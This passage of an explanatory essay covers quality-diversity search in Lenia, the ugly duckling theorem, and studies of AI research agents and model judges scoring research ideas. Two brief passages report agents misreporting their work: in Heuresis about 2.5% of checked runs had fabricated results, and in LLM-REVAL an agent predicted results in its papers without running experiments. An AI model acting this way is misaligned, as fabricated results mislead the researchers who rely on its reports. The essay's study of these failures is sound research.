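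1. It starts with a single VAE, which it trains on the patterns found so far. It repeats the training every 100 runs and gives more weight to recent patterns.
2. It waits until the VAE's error in rebuilding pictures stops falling. If the VAE also has enough patterns and has trained for long enough, HOLMES splits it.
3. It freezes the VAE, which becomes a parent, and uses a standard clustering method to divide the parent's patterns into two groups. The boundary between the groups never moves again.
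4. It creates two child VAEs and trains each on the patterns from one side of the boundary. The children can reuse what the parent has learned, which leaves them free to represent differences that the parent missed.
5. It sends each new pattern down the tree until the pattern reaches a VAE that has not split.
6. To choose the next run, it picks one of these unsplit VAEs at random and sets a goal in that VAE's descriptor space.

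The researchers stopped HOLMES's growth after 11 splits, which gave 23 VAEs, 12 of them unsplit. They compared HOLMES with a search that used one larger VAE, also retrained every 100 runs. The large VAE's features stopped changing after two rounds of training, when it had been trained on only 200 patterns. So retraining a descriptor, as AURORA does, doesn't guarantee that it will learn to represent new kinds of difference. The VAEs in HOLMES, by contrast, learned features that differed greatly from one another.

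To find out whether this helped, Etcheverry and colleagues looked at two broad categories of pattern. Localised patterns are compact and often move about like animals, while Turing-like patterns spread over the whole grid as stripes, spirals or spots. To choose a measure of variety for each category, the researchers had a human evaluator judge which of the five earlier spaces best matched a person's idea of variety. Even for a single evaluator, the best measure depended on the kind of pattern. Elliptical-Fourier agreed with the evaluator 98% of the time on localised patterns, and Lenia-Statistics agreed 92% of the time on Turing-like ones.

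By these measures, the search with one large VAE found a wide variety of localised patterns but little variety among Turing-like ones. HOLMES found more variety than random exploration in both categories. Feedback from a simulated user increased the variety further in whichever category that user preferred. After each split, a program scored each group of patterns by counting how many belonged to the preferred category, and HOLMES then searched more often in the groups with higher scores. This took 11 rounds of about six scores each, or some 66 scores in 5,000 runs. The result suggests that a little feedback is enough when the user can already recognise the desired kind of pattern.

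The most interesting discovery came when the researchers let HOLMES continue for another 10,000 runs without any feedback. It found creature-like patterns that formed out of a fluid-like background and could emit patterns themselves. Whether pattern-emitting life-forms existed in two-dimensional Lenia had been an open question. Etcheverry and colleagues write on their project page that they would have expected such creatures to evolve from the stable, localised patterns in one branch of the tree, but the creatures came from a group of "wavy" patterns in another branch. Although this is one striking case and not a measured advantage, a user who wanted creatures might well have given the wavy group a low score.

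In *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?*, Etcheverry, Chan and colleagues (2023) combined HOLMES with a three-dimensional version of Lenia that grows structures out of Minecraft blocks. They suggested that a community of players could guide the search towards whatever they found interesting. The essay describes the design but reports no measurements, so it doesn't show whether the earlier gains carry over. Other Lenia researchers still use a single learned space. For example, *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) uses AURORA with one VAE.

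### Why no descriptor space is neutral

A descriptor that includes every feature and favours none would not avoid these problems. The physicist Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling theorem" of 1969, named after Hans Christian Andersen's story, states that if every possible property counts equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

In a small example with three patterns, the glider is compact and moves, the blob is compact and stays still, and the stripes are spread out and stay still. The blob shares one of these two features with each of the other patterns, while the glider and the stripes share neither.

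Now count every predicate, meaning everything that can be true or false of a pattern, including combinations of the two features made with "and", "or" and "not". Two predicates that are true of exactly the same patterns count as one. For each of the three patterns a predicate is either true or false, so there are 2³ = 8 predicates:

| Predicate | Glider | Blob | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact and not compact | no | no | no |
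| Compact and moving | yes | no | no |
| Compact and still | no | yes | no |
| Spread out | no | no | yes |
| Compact | yes | yes | no |
| Compact and moving, or spread out and still | yes | no | yes |
| Still | no | yes | yes |
| Compact or not compact | yes | yes | yes |

The glider, the blob and the stripes all share the last predicate in the table. Each pair also shares one other predicate, so no pattern stands out. The glider and the blob share "compact", the blob and the stripes share "still", and the glider and the stripes share the long predicate in the sixth row.

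The same argument works for any number n of distinguishable patterns. Choose two of them. A predicate that both share must be true of those two, and it can be either true or false of each of the remaining n − 2. There are 2ⁿ⁻² ways to fill in the rest, whichever two patterns were chosen. ∎

The number of predicates grows very quickly with the number of features. As the pattern recognition blog 37steps explains, k yes-or-no features have 2ᵏ possible combinations, and there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ logical functions of those features. Eight features already give 2²⁵⁶ functions, or about 10⁷⁷. The blog concludes that somebody has to have a good idea of which features to choose.

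Which predicates seem to deserve more weight depends on the terms used to describe the patterns. "Compact and moving, or spread out and still" looks more contrived than "compact" only because the example started with "compact" and "moving". Suppose that another language has a single word, "matched", for the long predicate. Its speakers could describe the same patterns by whether they are matched and whether they are moving, and would have to express "compact" as "matched and moving, or unmatched and still". In their terms, the glider shares one feature with the stripes and none with the blob. A novelty search that had found only the glider would therefore prefer the stripes if it used the first language and the blob if it used the second.

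*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) groups the theorem with related problems, including the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future date and found to be green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't explain why people expect the next one to be green.

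*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) calls a "yes" answer absurd and identifies the assumptions that lead to it. Two of these are that every predicate two things both satisfy is a property they share, and that resemblance depends on how many properties they share. Anyone can reject the second assumption by giving more weight to features that matter for a purpose. A biologist looking for creature-like patterns has good reason to care about outlines, and the human evaluator's 98% agreement with Elliptical-Fourier supports that choice.

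This reply works well when people know what they are looking for. The theorem implies only that logic alone can't choose between descriptors, not that all descriptors are equally good. For a neglected research direction, however, people may disagree about the purpose. The referee who dismissed IBM's statistical translation and the researchers who built it wanted different things from a theory of language, so they would have weighted the same features of a paper differently.

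### From pictures to research directions

The theorem applies to research directions as much as to pictures, because it covers anything people can describe with predicates. The experimental result carries over less easily, because it depends on how far practical descriptors agree, and descriptors of research papers might agree more than descriptors of Lenia patterns do. A new method often brings new vocabulary, new data and new collaborators, so a descriptor of any one of these could partly reflect the others.

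There is also reason to expect the opposite. A Lenia picture contains everything the descriptor is meant to capture, but a research proposal leaves out much of what will later matter. A 1960s proposal to train several layers, for example, could not have described what such networks would eventually learn to represent. On the other hand, a language model can turn a text into hundreds of numbers, compared with the eight used for Lenia and the two used for sounds, which leaves more room to record a difference in method.

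The Lenia searches also had no quality score, so they show how a descriptor affects what a program explores, but not which candidates it throws away. The sound experiment included competition within cells, but it measured quality by resemblance to an existing sound. Neither experiment included a candidate that scored badly for years and then became the best of its kind, so neither tests whether a search would have kept neural networks.

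HOLMES freezes parents and boundaries, so later retraining can't erase a distinction it has already made. This would help a small research direction meet the sixth survival condition. But HOLMES splits a group only when the group has enough members, and then into just two parts. A handful of papers on an unusual method would probably end up inside a larger group, and the program would learn features that suit the majority. Etcheverry and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed boundaries make the system rigid.

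User feedback would also be a problem, because a panel of leading AI researchers asked to score groups of papers in 1970 would probably have steered the program away from neural networks. In Lenia, feedback increased variety within a category the simulated user already preferred, but the pattern-emitting creatures came from a group that the researchers had not expected to produce them.

Researchers could test the analogy directly by running the same idea generator twice, once with a descriptor based on topic and once with a descriptor based on method, and counting how many cells each archive fills in the other's space. The cross-space results for Lenia and for sounds make a large drop in filled cells plausible, but are not enough to predict its size. The test would not show which space is better for science. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, propose a research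 programme to turn ideas such as novelty and interest into objectives that a computer can calculate.

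## AI research agents that search for varied ideas

Researchers now run quality-diversity search on research ideas, using AI agents that propose the ideas, write the experiments and run them. So far the agents have produced few unusual ideas, and those few have scored poorly. It is hard to tell whether the ideas were bad or the agents had hardly worked on them.

### Six strategies in three areas of research

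*Heuresis* (2026) compared six search strategies in three areas of machine learning: pretraining language models, on-policy reinforcement learning (where a program learns from its own latest attempts) and unlearning (making a trained model forget selected material). The strategies were:

- *Greedy* search, the baseline, which builds on the best idea found so far.
- *MAP-Elites*, which keeps the best idea in each cell.
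- *Go-Explore*, which also keeps an archive and returns to stored ideas to explore onward from them.
- *Islands*, which evolves several populations of ideas side by side.
- *Curiosity* and *Omni*, two "divergent" strategies, which favour moving away from what the search has already found.

In these experiments, quality is how well an idea performs when an agent carries it out. Diversity is how much the ideas in a collection differ from one another, and a MAP-Elites descriptor has to capture these differences. Novelty is how much an idea differs from earlier work, on a scale that includes "Minor Similarity" and, above it, "Original". So a collection of ten different textbook methods is diverse but contains no novel ideas.

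In 3,222 scored runs, no idea was rated "Original", and only a few came as close as "Minor Similarity". Across all six strategies and three areas, only one of those few reached the top ten by quality, and the highest scores went to known methods.

On a plot of every idea's quality and novelty, the frontier consists of the ideas that no other idea beats on both counts. Changing the strategy moved ideas to different parts of the plot but did not push the frontier outward, so greater novelty still meant lower performance.

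In a check of 1,628 runs, the researchers confirmed 40 cases, or about 2.5%, in which an agent had fabricated its result. An archive magnifies the damage from even this small share, because a fabricated high score would keep every honestly scored idea of the same kind out of its cell until somebody noticed.

The lack of "Original" ideas is less serious than it sounds. Backpropagation generalised an older learning rule and resembled Werbos's technique, so a well-informed rater in 1986 might have rated it "Minor Similarity" at best.

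The low scores of the more novel ideas matter more, but they may partly reflect how little those ideas were refined. Known recipes perform well partly because many people have spent years refining them. The agents had far less time, with 3,222 runs divided among six strategies and three areas, or 179 for each combination. If an archive kept every idea and picked parents at random, an idea from the tenth run would become a parent about three times by the end (ln(179/10) ≈ 2.9). MAP-Elites keeps fewer ideas, so each gets somewhat more turns as a parent, but still not many. Direction C in the earlier example needed nine successful turns to overtake A.

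### Why IDEAgent reports a large improvement

*IDEAgent* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It also treats the search for research ideas as a quality-diversity problem, and it reports 3.89 times the score of the best rival system. Its agents develop ideas in lineages, repairing and refining each one in response to criticism on several criteria. The system also compares new proposals with finished ideas, their ancestors and the proposals it has rejected.

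Its score, called Yield, is the size of the largest set of ideas that are all good enough and all different from one another. With a quality score q, a distance d and two thresholds τ and δ, one can write this as

Yield = the largest |S| such that q(x) ≥ τ for every x in S, and d(x, y) ≥ δ for every pair x, y in S

Both sets of results can be right because Yield can rise while the frontier stays the same. Suppose two systems each produce four ideas with a quality of 0.7, above the threshold of 0.6, and all eight ideas closely resemble published work. If the first system's ideas are four versions of one method and the second's use four different methods, their Yields are 1 and 4, even though the second system's ideas are no better or more novel than the first's.

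The two projects also judged different things. Heuresis scored ideas by running them. IDEAgent attributes gains in proposals' logical rigour and clarity to repair and refinement, but a clear and sound proposal can still fail when somebody tries it.

The improvement is large partly because the rivals did badly. IDEAgent achieved a Yield above zero on eight times as many topics as its rival. There were only 32 topics, all in computer science, so the rival had a Yield above zero on at most four.

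Yield has the same drawback for a neglected direction as the minimum score in the earlier example, because an idea below the threshold adds nothing, however different it is. IDEAgent's repairs may reduce this problem by lifting a weak idea over the threshold before the count. The comparison with rejected proposals could make it worse by steering the system away from ideas similar to those it has rejected. The multi-layer networks of 1986 closely resembled those that Widrow's group had given up on, so a system that had rejected the earlier networks might have avoided the later ones too.

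### A comparison with human papers

Heuresis and IDEAgent compare agents with other agents, while *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares them with people. Tang and Yang divided 12 scientific fields into 155 research areas by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. For each area, they repeatedly drew sets of five related papers, gave each set to an agent and asked for a new idea. They combined five agent frameworks with five language models and collected 219,655 valid ideas.

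Every framework was told to produce novel ideas, and one was told to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before". All but the simplest could also search a database for papers beyond the five they started from, but only for papers available at the date of those five.

To measure variety, Tang and Yang turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings e₁ and e₂ is

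d(e₁, e₂) = 1 − cos(angle between e₁ and e₂)

It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Exploration breadth is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in a research area. The table gives this and three other comparisons. The human papers in the first row are the starting papers, and those in the other rows are later papers that cite at least one of them.

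| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. Using several models did little to widen the spread. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, and between ideas from different frameworks 0.572, so the systems largely proposed the same ideas. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five models, had the lowest breadth, at 0.518. It is no longer among the strongest models available, and newer ones may behave differently.

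Mathematics was the only field in which the AI ideas were not more concentrated than the human papers, and the only one in which the difference in citation score was not statistically significant. Even there, the AI ideas stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did. This exception can't readily be connected with AI's recent disproofs of conjectures that most experts believed, because breadth measures how much ideas differ, not whether any of them is right. It also rests on only ten of the 155 areas.

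The last two rows of the table have little bearing on neglected directions. An agent scores well on the keyword measure by naming the topics that will be most popular a year later. An agent that proposed training multi-layer networks in 1970 would have scored badly, because hardly anybody wrote about them in 1971. The citation score of an AI idea is the average for the 20 human papers with the most similar embeddings, so it too favours ideas in popular areas. When Tang and Yang tried the method on human papers, it predicted a paper's own citations only weakly (correlation 0.155).

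They also had a language model separate each idea into a question and one or more methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was missing from the five starting papers, but 90.4% had a new method. The shortage of new questions is less worrying for neglected directions than it looks, because neural networks and statistical translation were new methods for old questions, such as how to recognise a pattern or translate a sentence. But a method counted as new if it was absent from just those five papers, which is a low bar.

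### What embeddings leave out

An average distance can hide clusters. Suppose one agent produces two pairs of near-identical ideas, with a distance of 0 within each pair and 0.9 between the pairs. The six distances average (0 + 0 + 4 × 0.9)/6 = 0.6. A second agent produces four ideas that are all 0.6 apart, so its average is the same even though it has found four directions instead of two. If all the ideas are good enough, yield with a minimum distance of 0.5 is 2 for the first agent and 4 for the second.

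*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found such clusters among product ideas. Pushing a model towards eccentricity spread its ideas outward but left the clusters in place. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, an agent that repeatedly revised ideas to make them bolder greatly reduced their diversity.

A second problem is that an embedding combines everything in a text, including its topic, method, vocabulary and style. It may therefore place an SVM paper and a network paper close together because both are about digits, as in the digit replay, and place two papers that use the same network far apart because one is about digits and the other about speech. The method is often what matters in a neglected direction, but it may take up only a sentence or two of an abstract.

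Language models are still poor at tracing methods from paper to paper, which requires more than noticing that two texts are alike. In *Ideas Have Genomes* (2026), the best system correctly answered 27.3% of questions on how research ideas descend from one another.

Style may also account for some of the gap between AI ideas and human papers, because a single model's writing tends to vary less than that of hundreds of researchers. Tang and Yang checked their result by measuring how far ideas lay from the centre of each area, and the AI ideas were again more concentrated. But the check used the same embeddings, so it can't rule out an effect of style.

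The numbers also have no natural unit. A difference of 0.045 in average distance doesn't show how many research directions the agents missed, or whether they missed any that mattered. The finding that AI ideas are more alike is credible because studies that don't use embeddings support it, but the 7.5% figure doesn't mean a 7.5% loss of scientific variety.

### The kind of idea that models repeat

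Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared ideas using labels instead of distances. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier papers that could have led to its idea. They then asked nine language models for an idea based on the same earlier papers. They also used a language model to help rewrite the human ideas as proposals, which makes writing style a less likely explanation for any difference. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, then labelled every idea by the reason for doing the research and the kind of contribution, with seven options for each.

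The models often proposed connecting existing work. They justified between 47% and 64% of their ideas by a gap between separate bodies of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The main contribution of between 22% and 39% of the models' ideas was a synthesis of existing methods, compared with 5% of the human ideas. Human researchers more often explained or measured something, built a tool or pointed out a risk.

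The task encouraged this habit, because the models were given a handful of papers and asked to look for gaps across them. The human authors had not started with that instruction. Their ideas had also passed peer review, while the models' ideas had not gone through any selection. Still, the difference is large and appeared in every model tested.

Combining methods is not always a weakness, since backpropagation was developed by putting existing ideas together. But some of those ideas were in theses on rounding errors and political forecasting, and a model that combines the papers it is given could have used them only if someone had included those theses.

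The papers a model is given strongly influence the ideas it proposes. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 45,000 ideas generated with and without sets of eight papers. Ideas based on the same set were 6% to 18% less diverse than those generated without papers. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets, four of the five ways of choosing papers gave 10% to 18% more diversity than using none. They also removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In 79% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on all four parts of the proposal. Changing the reading list is therefore an easy way to get more varied ideas, though average quality and novelty changed little.

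Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, asked whether unusual proposals might be opportunities people had overlooked. They gave agents the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers published in 2026. Even human papers rarely match each other closely, so the researchers used the rate at which they do as the baseline. The proposals matched human papers at 18% of that rate. They matched on problems and motivations far more often than on concrete approaches, and populations up to 17 times larger did not close the gap.

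Experts who didn't know where the proposals came from gave the lowest ratings to those that didn't resemble any human paper. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities, which is probably true of most of them. But these proposals scored furthest behind the others on expected success, which experts had also misjudged for neural networks and statistical translation.

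Training can make models' ideas more varied. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small model with eight billion parameters and measured how evenly its ideas covered seven broad kinds of research. The score rose from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to regularly using about 1.4 more kinds. Part of the gain came from randomly swapping some of the model's actions early in its exploration.

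Training on results, by contrast, makes a model's ideas less varied. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained a model on whether its ideas improved a program's performance. The ideas became more useful but shifted towards categories that already worked. This resembles the funding of AI around 1970, except that the model becomes less likely to propose unpopular directions in the first place.

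### Does variety help agents get results?

The evidence that variety helps research agents comes mainly from Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*. They examined 11,000 attempts by agents at 75 machine learning competitions. For each attempt, they recorded the types of model the agent planned to use in its first five or so ideas. They measured variety by entropy, which is zero if every plan uses the same type and rises as plans spread evenly over more types. Entropy correlated with the rate at which agents won medals (r = 0.57).

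This correlation could arise because better language models both know more methods and write better code. The results did fall into two groups, three stronger models and three weaker ones. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a single model on 22 of the competitions. When they changed the instructions to ask for similar ideas, performance fell. The new instructions also dropped a request to begin with a simple idea and move on to more complex ones, so reduced variety may not explain the whole drop. The experiment also doesn't show that adding variety would improve performance, because it only tested reducing it.

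Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in *FML-bench*. They ran six agents on 18 research tasks, all with the same language model and 100 steps per attempt. They measured variety as the number of distinct clusters of programs an agent produced, relative to its number of working steps. This measure had almost no correlation with the final result (0.012).

OpenEvolve, an agent with an archive in the style of MAP-Elites, produced the most clusters but came fourth of the six agents. Its many different solutions stayed closer to the starting program than any other agent's, reaching a maximum distance of about 42, compared with 140 for the leading agent. Distance from the starting program had a weak positive correlation with results (0.115), but Zou and colleagues tested 12 measures, and one correlation of that strength could easily be due to chance.

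The two studies are compatible because they measured variety at different stages. Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured the variety of broad model types in the opening plans, where a poor choice can waste the whole attempt. Zou and colleagues measured variety in finished code over 100 steps, where many of the differences may be superficial.

In the second study, the agents' performance also depended on the type of task. A greedy agent, which kept a change only if it brought an immediate improvement, averaged 0.192, almost the same as the most elaborate agent's 0.193. It ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth out of seven on tasks where they seldom did. The seventh agent, which the researchers added later, began greedily and switched to several branches when progress stopped. It had the highest average, 0.208. Neglected directions, such as multi-layer networks in the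 1960s, are like the tasks where small changes seldom helped.

Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, reach a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis. Covering more directions pays off most when many look plausible but few can compete. A simple version of the argument supposes that each direction has an independent chance p of being competitive, so that k directions include at least one good one with probability

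1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each direction has an independent 50% chance of being good, going from two directions to eight raises the chance that at least one is good from 75% to over 99%. If each has a 10% chance, the increase is larger, from 19% to 57%. But with the same total effort, each of the eight directions gets only a quarter as much. If a good direction needs long development before its quality becomes visible, an agent can try all eight without recognising any good ones among them.

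Choi and colleagues' system, AIM, groups ideas into clusters and ranks the clusters by promise. The ranking depends on both how well related ideas have scored and how little evidence there is for an idea, which gives untried directions some chance. A direction that several people have tried without success gets less of a chance. AIM beat the strongest rival by 1.6 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 4.9 on another.

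### Generated, distinguished or kept?

The evidence is strongest that the first survival condition is not met. Agents stay near the papers they start from, different models propose similar ideas, and few ideas in Heuresis were even moderately novel. Letting a model search the literature itself doesn't seem to make its ideas more original. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) found that searching made ideas clearer and more feasible but didn't change their originality scores, although a model assigned those scores and they were its least reliable. The failure is partial, since different reading lists and different training each produced more variety.

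It is largely unknown whether agents would distinguish an unusual direction from its rivals. None of these studies took a direction that later succeeded and checked whether an embedding of its early papers separated it from the standard approach. To make their labels work across fields, Chen and colleagues removed any that were tied to a particular technique, so the labels would not be a safe substitute for an embedding. If an archive used the remaining labels as its cells, a better way to train SVMs and a better way to train neural networks could both count as "optimization" and compete for the same cell.

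Keeping an unusual idea is easier, at least in principle. MAP-Elites can keep a weak idea in a cell of its own, and AIM never removes an idea from its pool. But AIM redraws its clusters from the whole pool in every round, so an idea that once had a cluster to itself can end up in a larger one, where it competes with other ideas.

Agents seem much worse at developing ideas than at storing them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two researchers compared agents' work with projects they had done earlier on the same questions. The agents proposed hypotheses that resembled the researchers' first approaches, and committed to unpromising ones too quickly. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes one long run in which the agent avoided risk after failures. An unconventional direction usually fails at first, so an agent with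 this habit would abandon it early even if the archive kept it.

The low scores in Heuresis could therefore have come from poor ideas or from good ideas that were not developed enough. Researchers could learn more by giving each of the few ideas rated "Minor Similarity" 179 runs, as many as a whole strategy had in one area. If some of them matched the known recipes, lack of development would be the main problem. If none did, the result would be harder to interpret, because multi-layer networks also failed for years before they succeeded.

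## How model judges score unconventional work

Running every idea, as Heuresis did, is expensive, so many systems ask a language model to score ideas before testing them. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that these scores usually measure subjective qualities such as novelty and excitement. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that some agents also use a model's judgement to decide which ideas to run in full. A low score may therefore prevent the experiment that could show the judge was wrong.

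The judge matters as much as the descriptor, because it picks the winner among the ideas that the descriptor groups together to compete. Linguists and engineers argued openly over the right standard for speech recognition and translation. A model judge's standard, by contrast, comes from its instructions and from preferences it picked up in training, and users may not notice that the standard could have been different.

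A bias against unconventional ideas is not always harmful. If a judge takes 0.2 off the score of every unconventional idea, the best one still wins in a cell that contains only unconventional ideas. The bias does harm if unconventional ideas share a cell with conventional ones, if the archive has a minimum score, or if the search favours high-scoring parents.

Separate cells in MAP-Elites don't help if the judge's penalty grows with how unusual an idea is. For example, two ideas in one cell might have true qualities of 0.60 and 0.50. If the judge takes 0.25 off the first because it is very unusual and 0.10 off the second, their scores are 0.35 and 0.40, and MAP-Elites keeps the worse idea.

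### Judged novelty and later research

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, compared a model judge's scores with what researchers went on to publish. The method has four steps:

1. It sets a cutoff date, June 2023, and lets an idea generator search only papers published before then.
2. It computes embeddings of the ideas and of 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months.
3. It takes the 20 papers closest to each idea and counts those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 as matches.
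4. It gives each idea the score of its most successful match, or zero if it has none.

A matched paper p scores

h(p) = 0.6 · c + 0.4 · v

where c is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise.

Jiang used one language model to generate 200 ideas on ten topics. For half of them the model read earlier papers, and for the other half it received only the topic's name. A different model then scored every idea three times on a scale of 1 to 10.

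| Average | Ideas based on papers | Ideas based on a topic name |
|---|---|---|
| HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Share of ideas with a match | 81% | 42% |
| Judge's overall score | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge's novelty score | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge's expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |

The ideas based on papers scored 2.5 times as high on HindSight as the other ideas, but the judge gave the two groups almost identical overall scores and predicted more impact for the other ideas. Among the ideas based on papers, the judge's novelty scores correlated negatively with HindSight scores (−0.29). The correlation among the other ideas was −0.14, which could be due to chance. Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. For instance, a broad game-theoretic framework for aligning several AI agents received 8.0 from the judge but matched no later paper.

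The size of the gap depends on how strictly a match is defined. With a similarity threshold of 0.93 the ratio falls to 1.1, and at 0.965 it rises to 3.8. Most of the gap comes from the difference in the share of ideas that matched anything at all. Dividing each average score by that share gives about 0.37 and 0.28 per matched idea, a ratio of only 1.3. The generator's training data ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the ideas were supposed to anticipate, although both groups of ideas had this advantage.

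The negative correlation is partly built into the method. Most papers continue earlier work, so an idea unlike anything published before June 2023 will probably be unlike most papers from the next 30 months too. Even a perfect judge of novelty could produce a negative correlation. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and that the score may undervalue revolutionary ideas. A 1970 proposal to train multi-layer networks would probably have scored close to zero, and done badly on Tang and Yang's keyword measure too. HindSight is useful for testing whether a judge can anticipate research trends, but it would miss a neglected direction.

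Jiang's examples suggest that a judge could underrate an unconventional direction because it looks incremental, as backpropagation might have. The judge tended to give lower scores to specific technical ideas that looked incremental, including one on image generation that closely matched a later paper with 53 citations.

### Review scores and the disruption index

The disruption index tries to identify unconventional papers from the way later papers cite them. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed it in 2017. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) writes it as

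D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and Nₖ the number that cite its references but not the paper. A score of 1 means that everyone who builds on the paper ignores its predecessors. A score of −1 means that everyone who cites it also cites them.

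Suppose a paper on a new learning rule cites two older papers, and ten later papers cite at least one of the three. Six cite only the new paper, two cite it together with an older one, and two cite only the older ones. The index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. If 30 more papers then cite only the older work, the index falls to (6 − 2)/40 = 0.1, although the new paper's citations haven't changed. The index for a paper in a neglected direction would stay low for years in this way, because most of the field continues to build on the older work.

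The index has other weaknesses. It infers intellectual relationships from citations, but researchers also cite papers that did not influence their ideas (*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, 2025). Changes in citation habits distort comparisons between periods. Leibel and Bornmann (2023) reviewed the literature in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* and concluded that the index needs more validation before anyone uses it to evaluate research.

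*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared the index with the scores that human reviewers and nine language models gave the same papers. Both kinds of reviewer tended to score disruptive papers lower. The correlation was −0.09 for humans and −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, the most negative of the nine models. Both correlations are weak, and even the larger one accounts for only about 4% of the variation (0.21² ≈ 0.04). But a search that applies the same small preference thousands of times can still change what an archive contains.

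The same model predicted citations over five years slightly better than the human reviewers (a correlation of 0.21 versus 0.14). A judge can therefore predict popularity better while showing a stronger preference for work that builds on existing research. The models may have had an unfair advantage, because these papers were old enough for the training data to include later discussions of them.

All nine models gave high scores, averaging between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10. For papers that human reviewers had rated below 3, the models were off by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on average. Generous scores help bad ideas get past a minimum score just as much as they help neglected directions, and they leave little difference between the two.

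Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found no such human bias in 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Huang used a newer measure of disruption that learns one vector for the work leading up to a paper and another for the work that follows, then compares their directions. Human review scores had almost no correlation with disruption (within 0.005 of zero), and accepted and rejected papers were equally disruptive on average. The two studies may disagree because they used different measures. Huang also could not follow the 71% of rejected papers that never reappeared elsewhere, and some of those could well have pursued a neglected direction.

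Huang also asked a small model, GPT-4o mini, to rate each paper's potential for disruption from its title and abstract. When one paper was among the 2% most cited and the other was not, the model rated the highly cited paper higher only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The ratings therefore did little to identify influential papers in advance. This doesn't prove that the model misjudged disruption, because its instructions told it to treat disruption and citations as different things.

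### Papers that model reviewers kept rejecting

Researchers can revise a rejected paper and resubmit it, which should give an unconventional idea a second chance. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated this process in *LLM-REVAL*, using 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and a set of papers written by a language model on the same subjects. A model reviewer scored every paper, and a paper needed an average of 6 out of 10 for acceptance. A second model revised the rejected papers in response to the reviews.

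In the first round, the reviewer accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones. After two revisions, it had accepted every model-written paper. After five, it still rejected 5% of the human papers, including one that ICLR had accepted in 2024. The research agent had predicted the results in the model-written papers instead of running experiments.

Li and colleagues traced the low scores partly to critical statements. Human-written papers on bias, risks, attacks and limitations scored lower, as did those with more negative words in their abstracts. This could affect proposals for neglected directions, which often have to explain what is wrong with the standard approach. However, there is little evidence of lasting rejection. At most five papers were still unsuccessful after all the revisions, and their original human reviewers had given them only about 5 out of 10.

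The evidence for a bias towards model-written style is stronger. When a language model polished 40% of the text in low-scoring human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. In MAP-Elites, a 0.25-point gain from style alone could let a weaker idea replace a better one.

### Judges trained on results

Most of the judges described so far had no special training for the task, but training on the results of past research makes a large difference. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers, each labeled with the idea that had won on more benchmarks. On 1,585 newer pairs, the trained model, combined with a system for finding related papers, picked the winner 77% of the time. Without this training, the model did no better than guessing.

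Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to experts in language processing, five for each pair. The experts' majority verdict was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. The system also did well when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one, which often misled the experts. These results weaken any argument that a model judge must share the prejudices of the field. The system was less convincing on unpublished ideas, where it got 21 of 33 pairs right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about 8% of the time.

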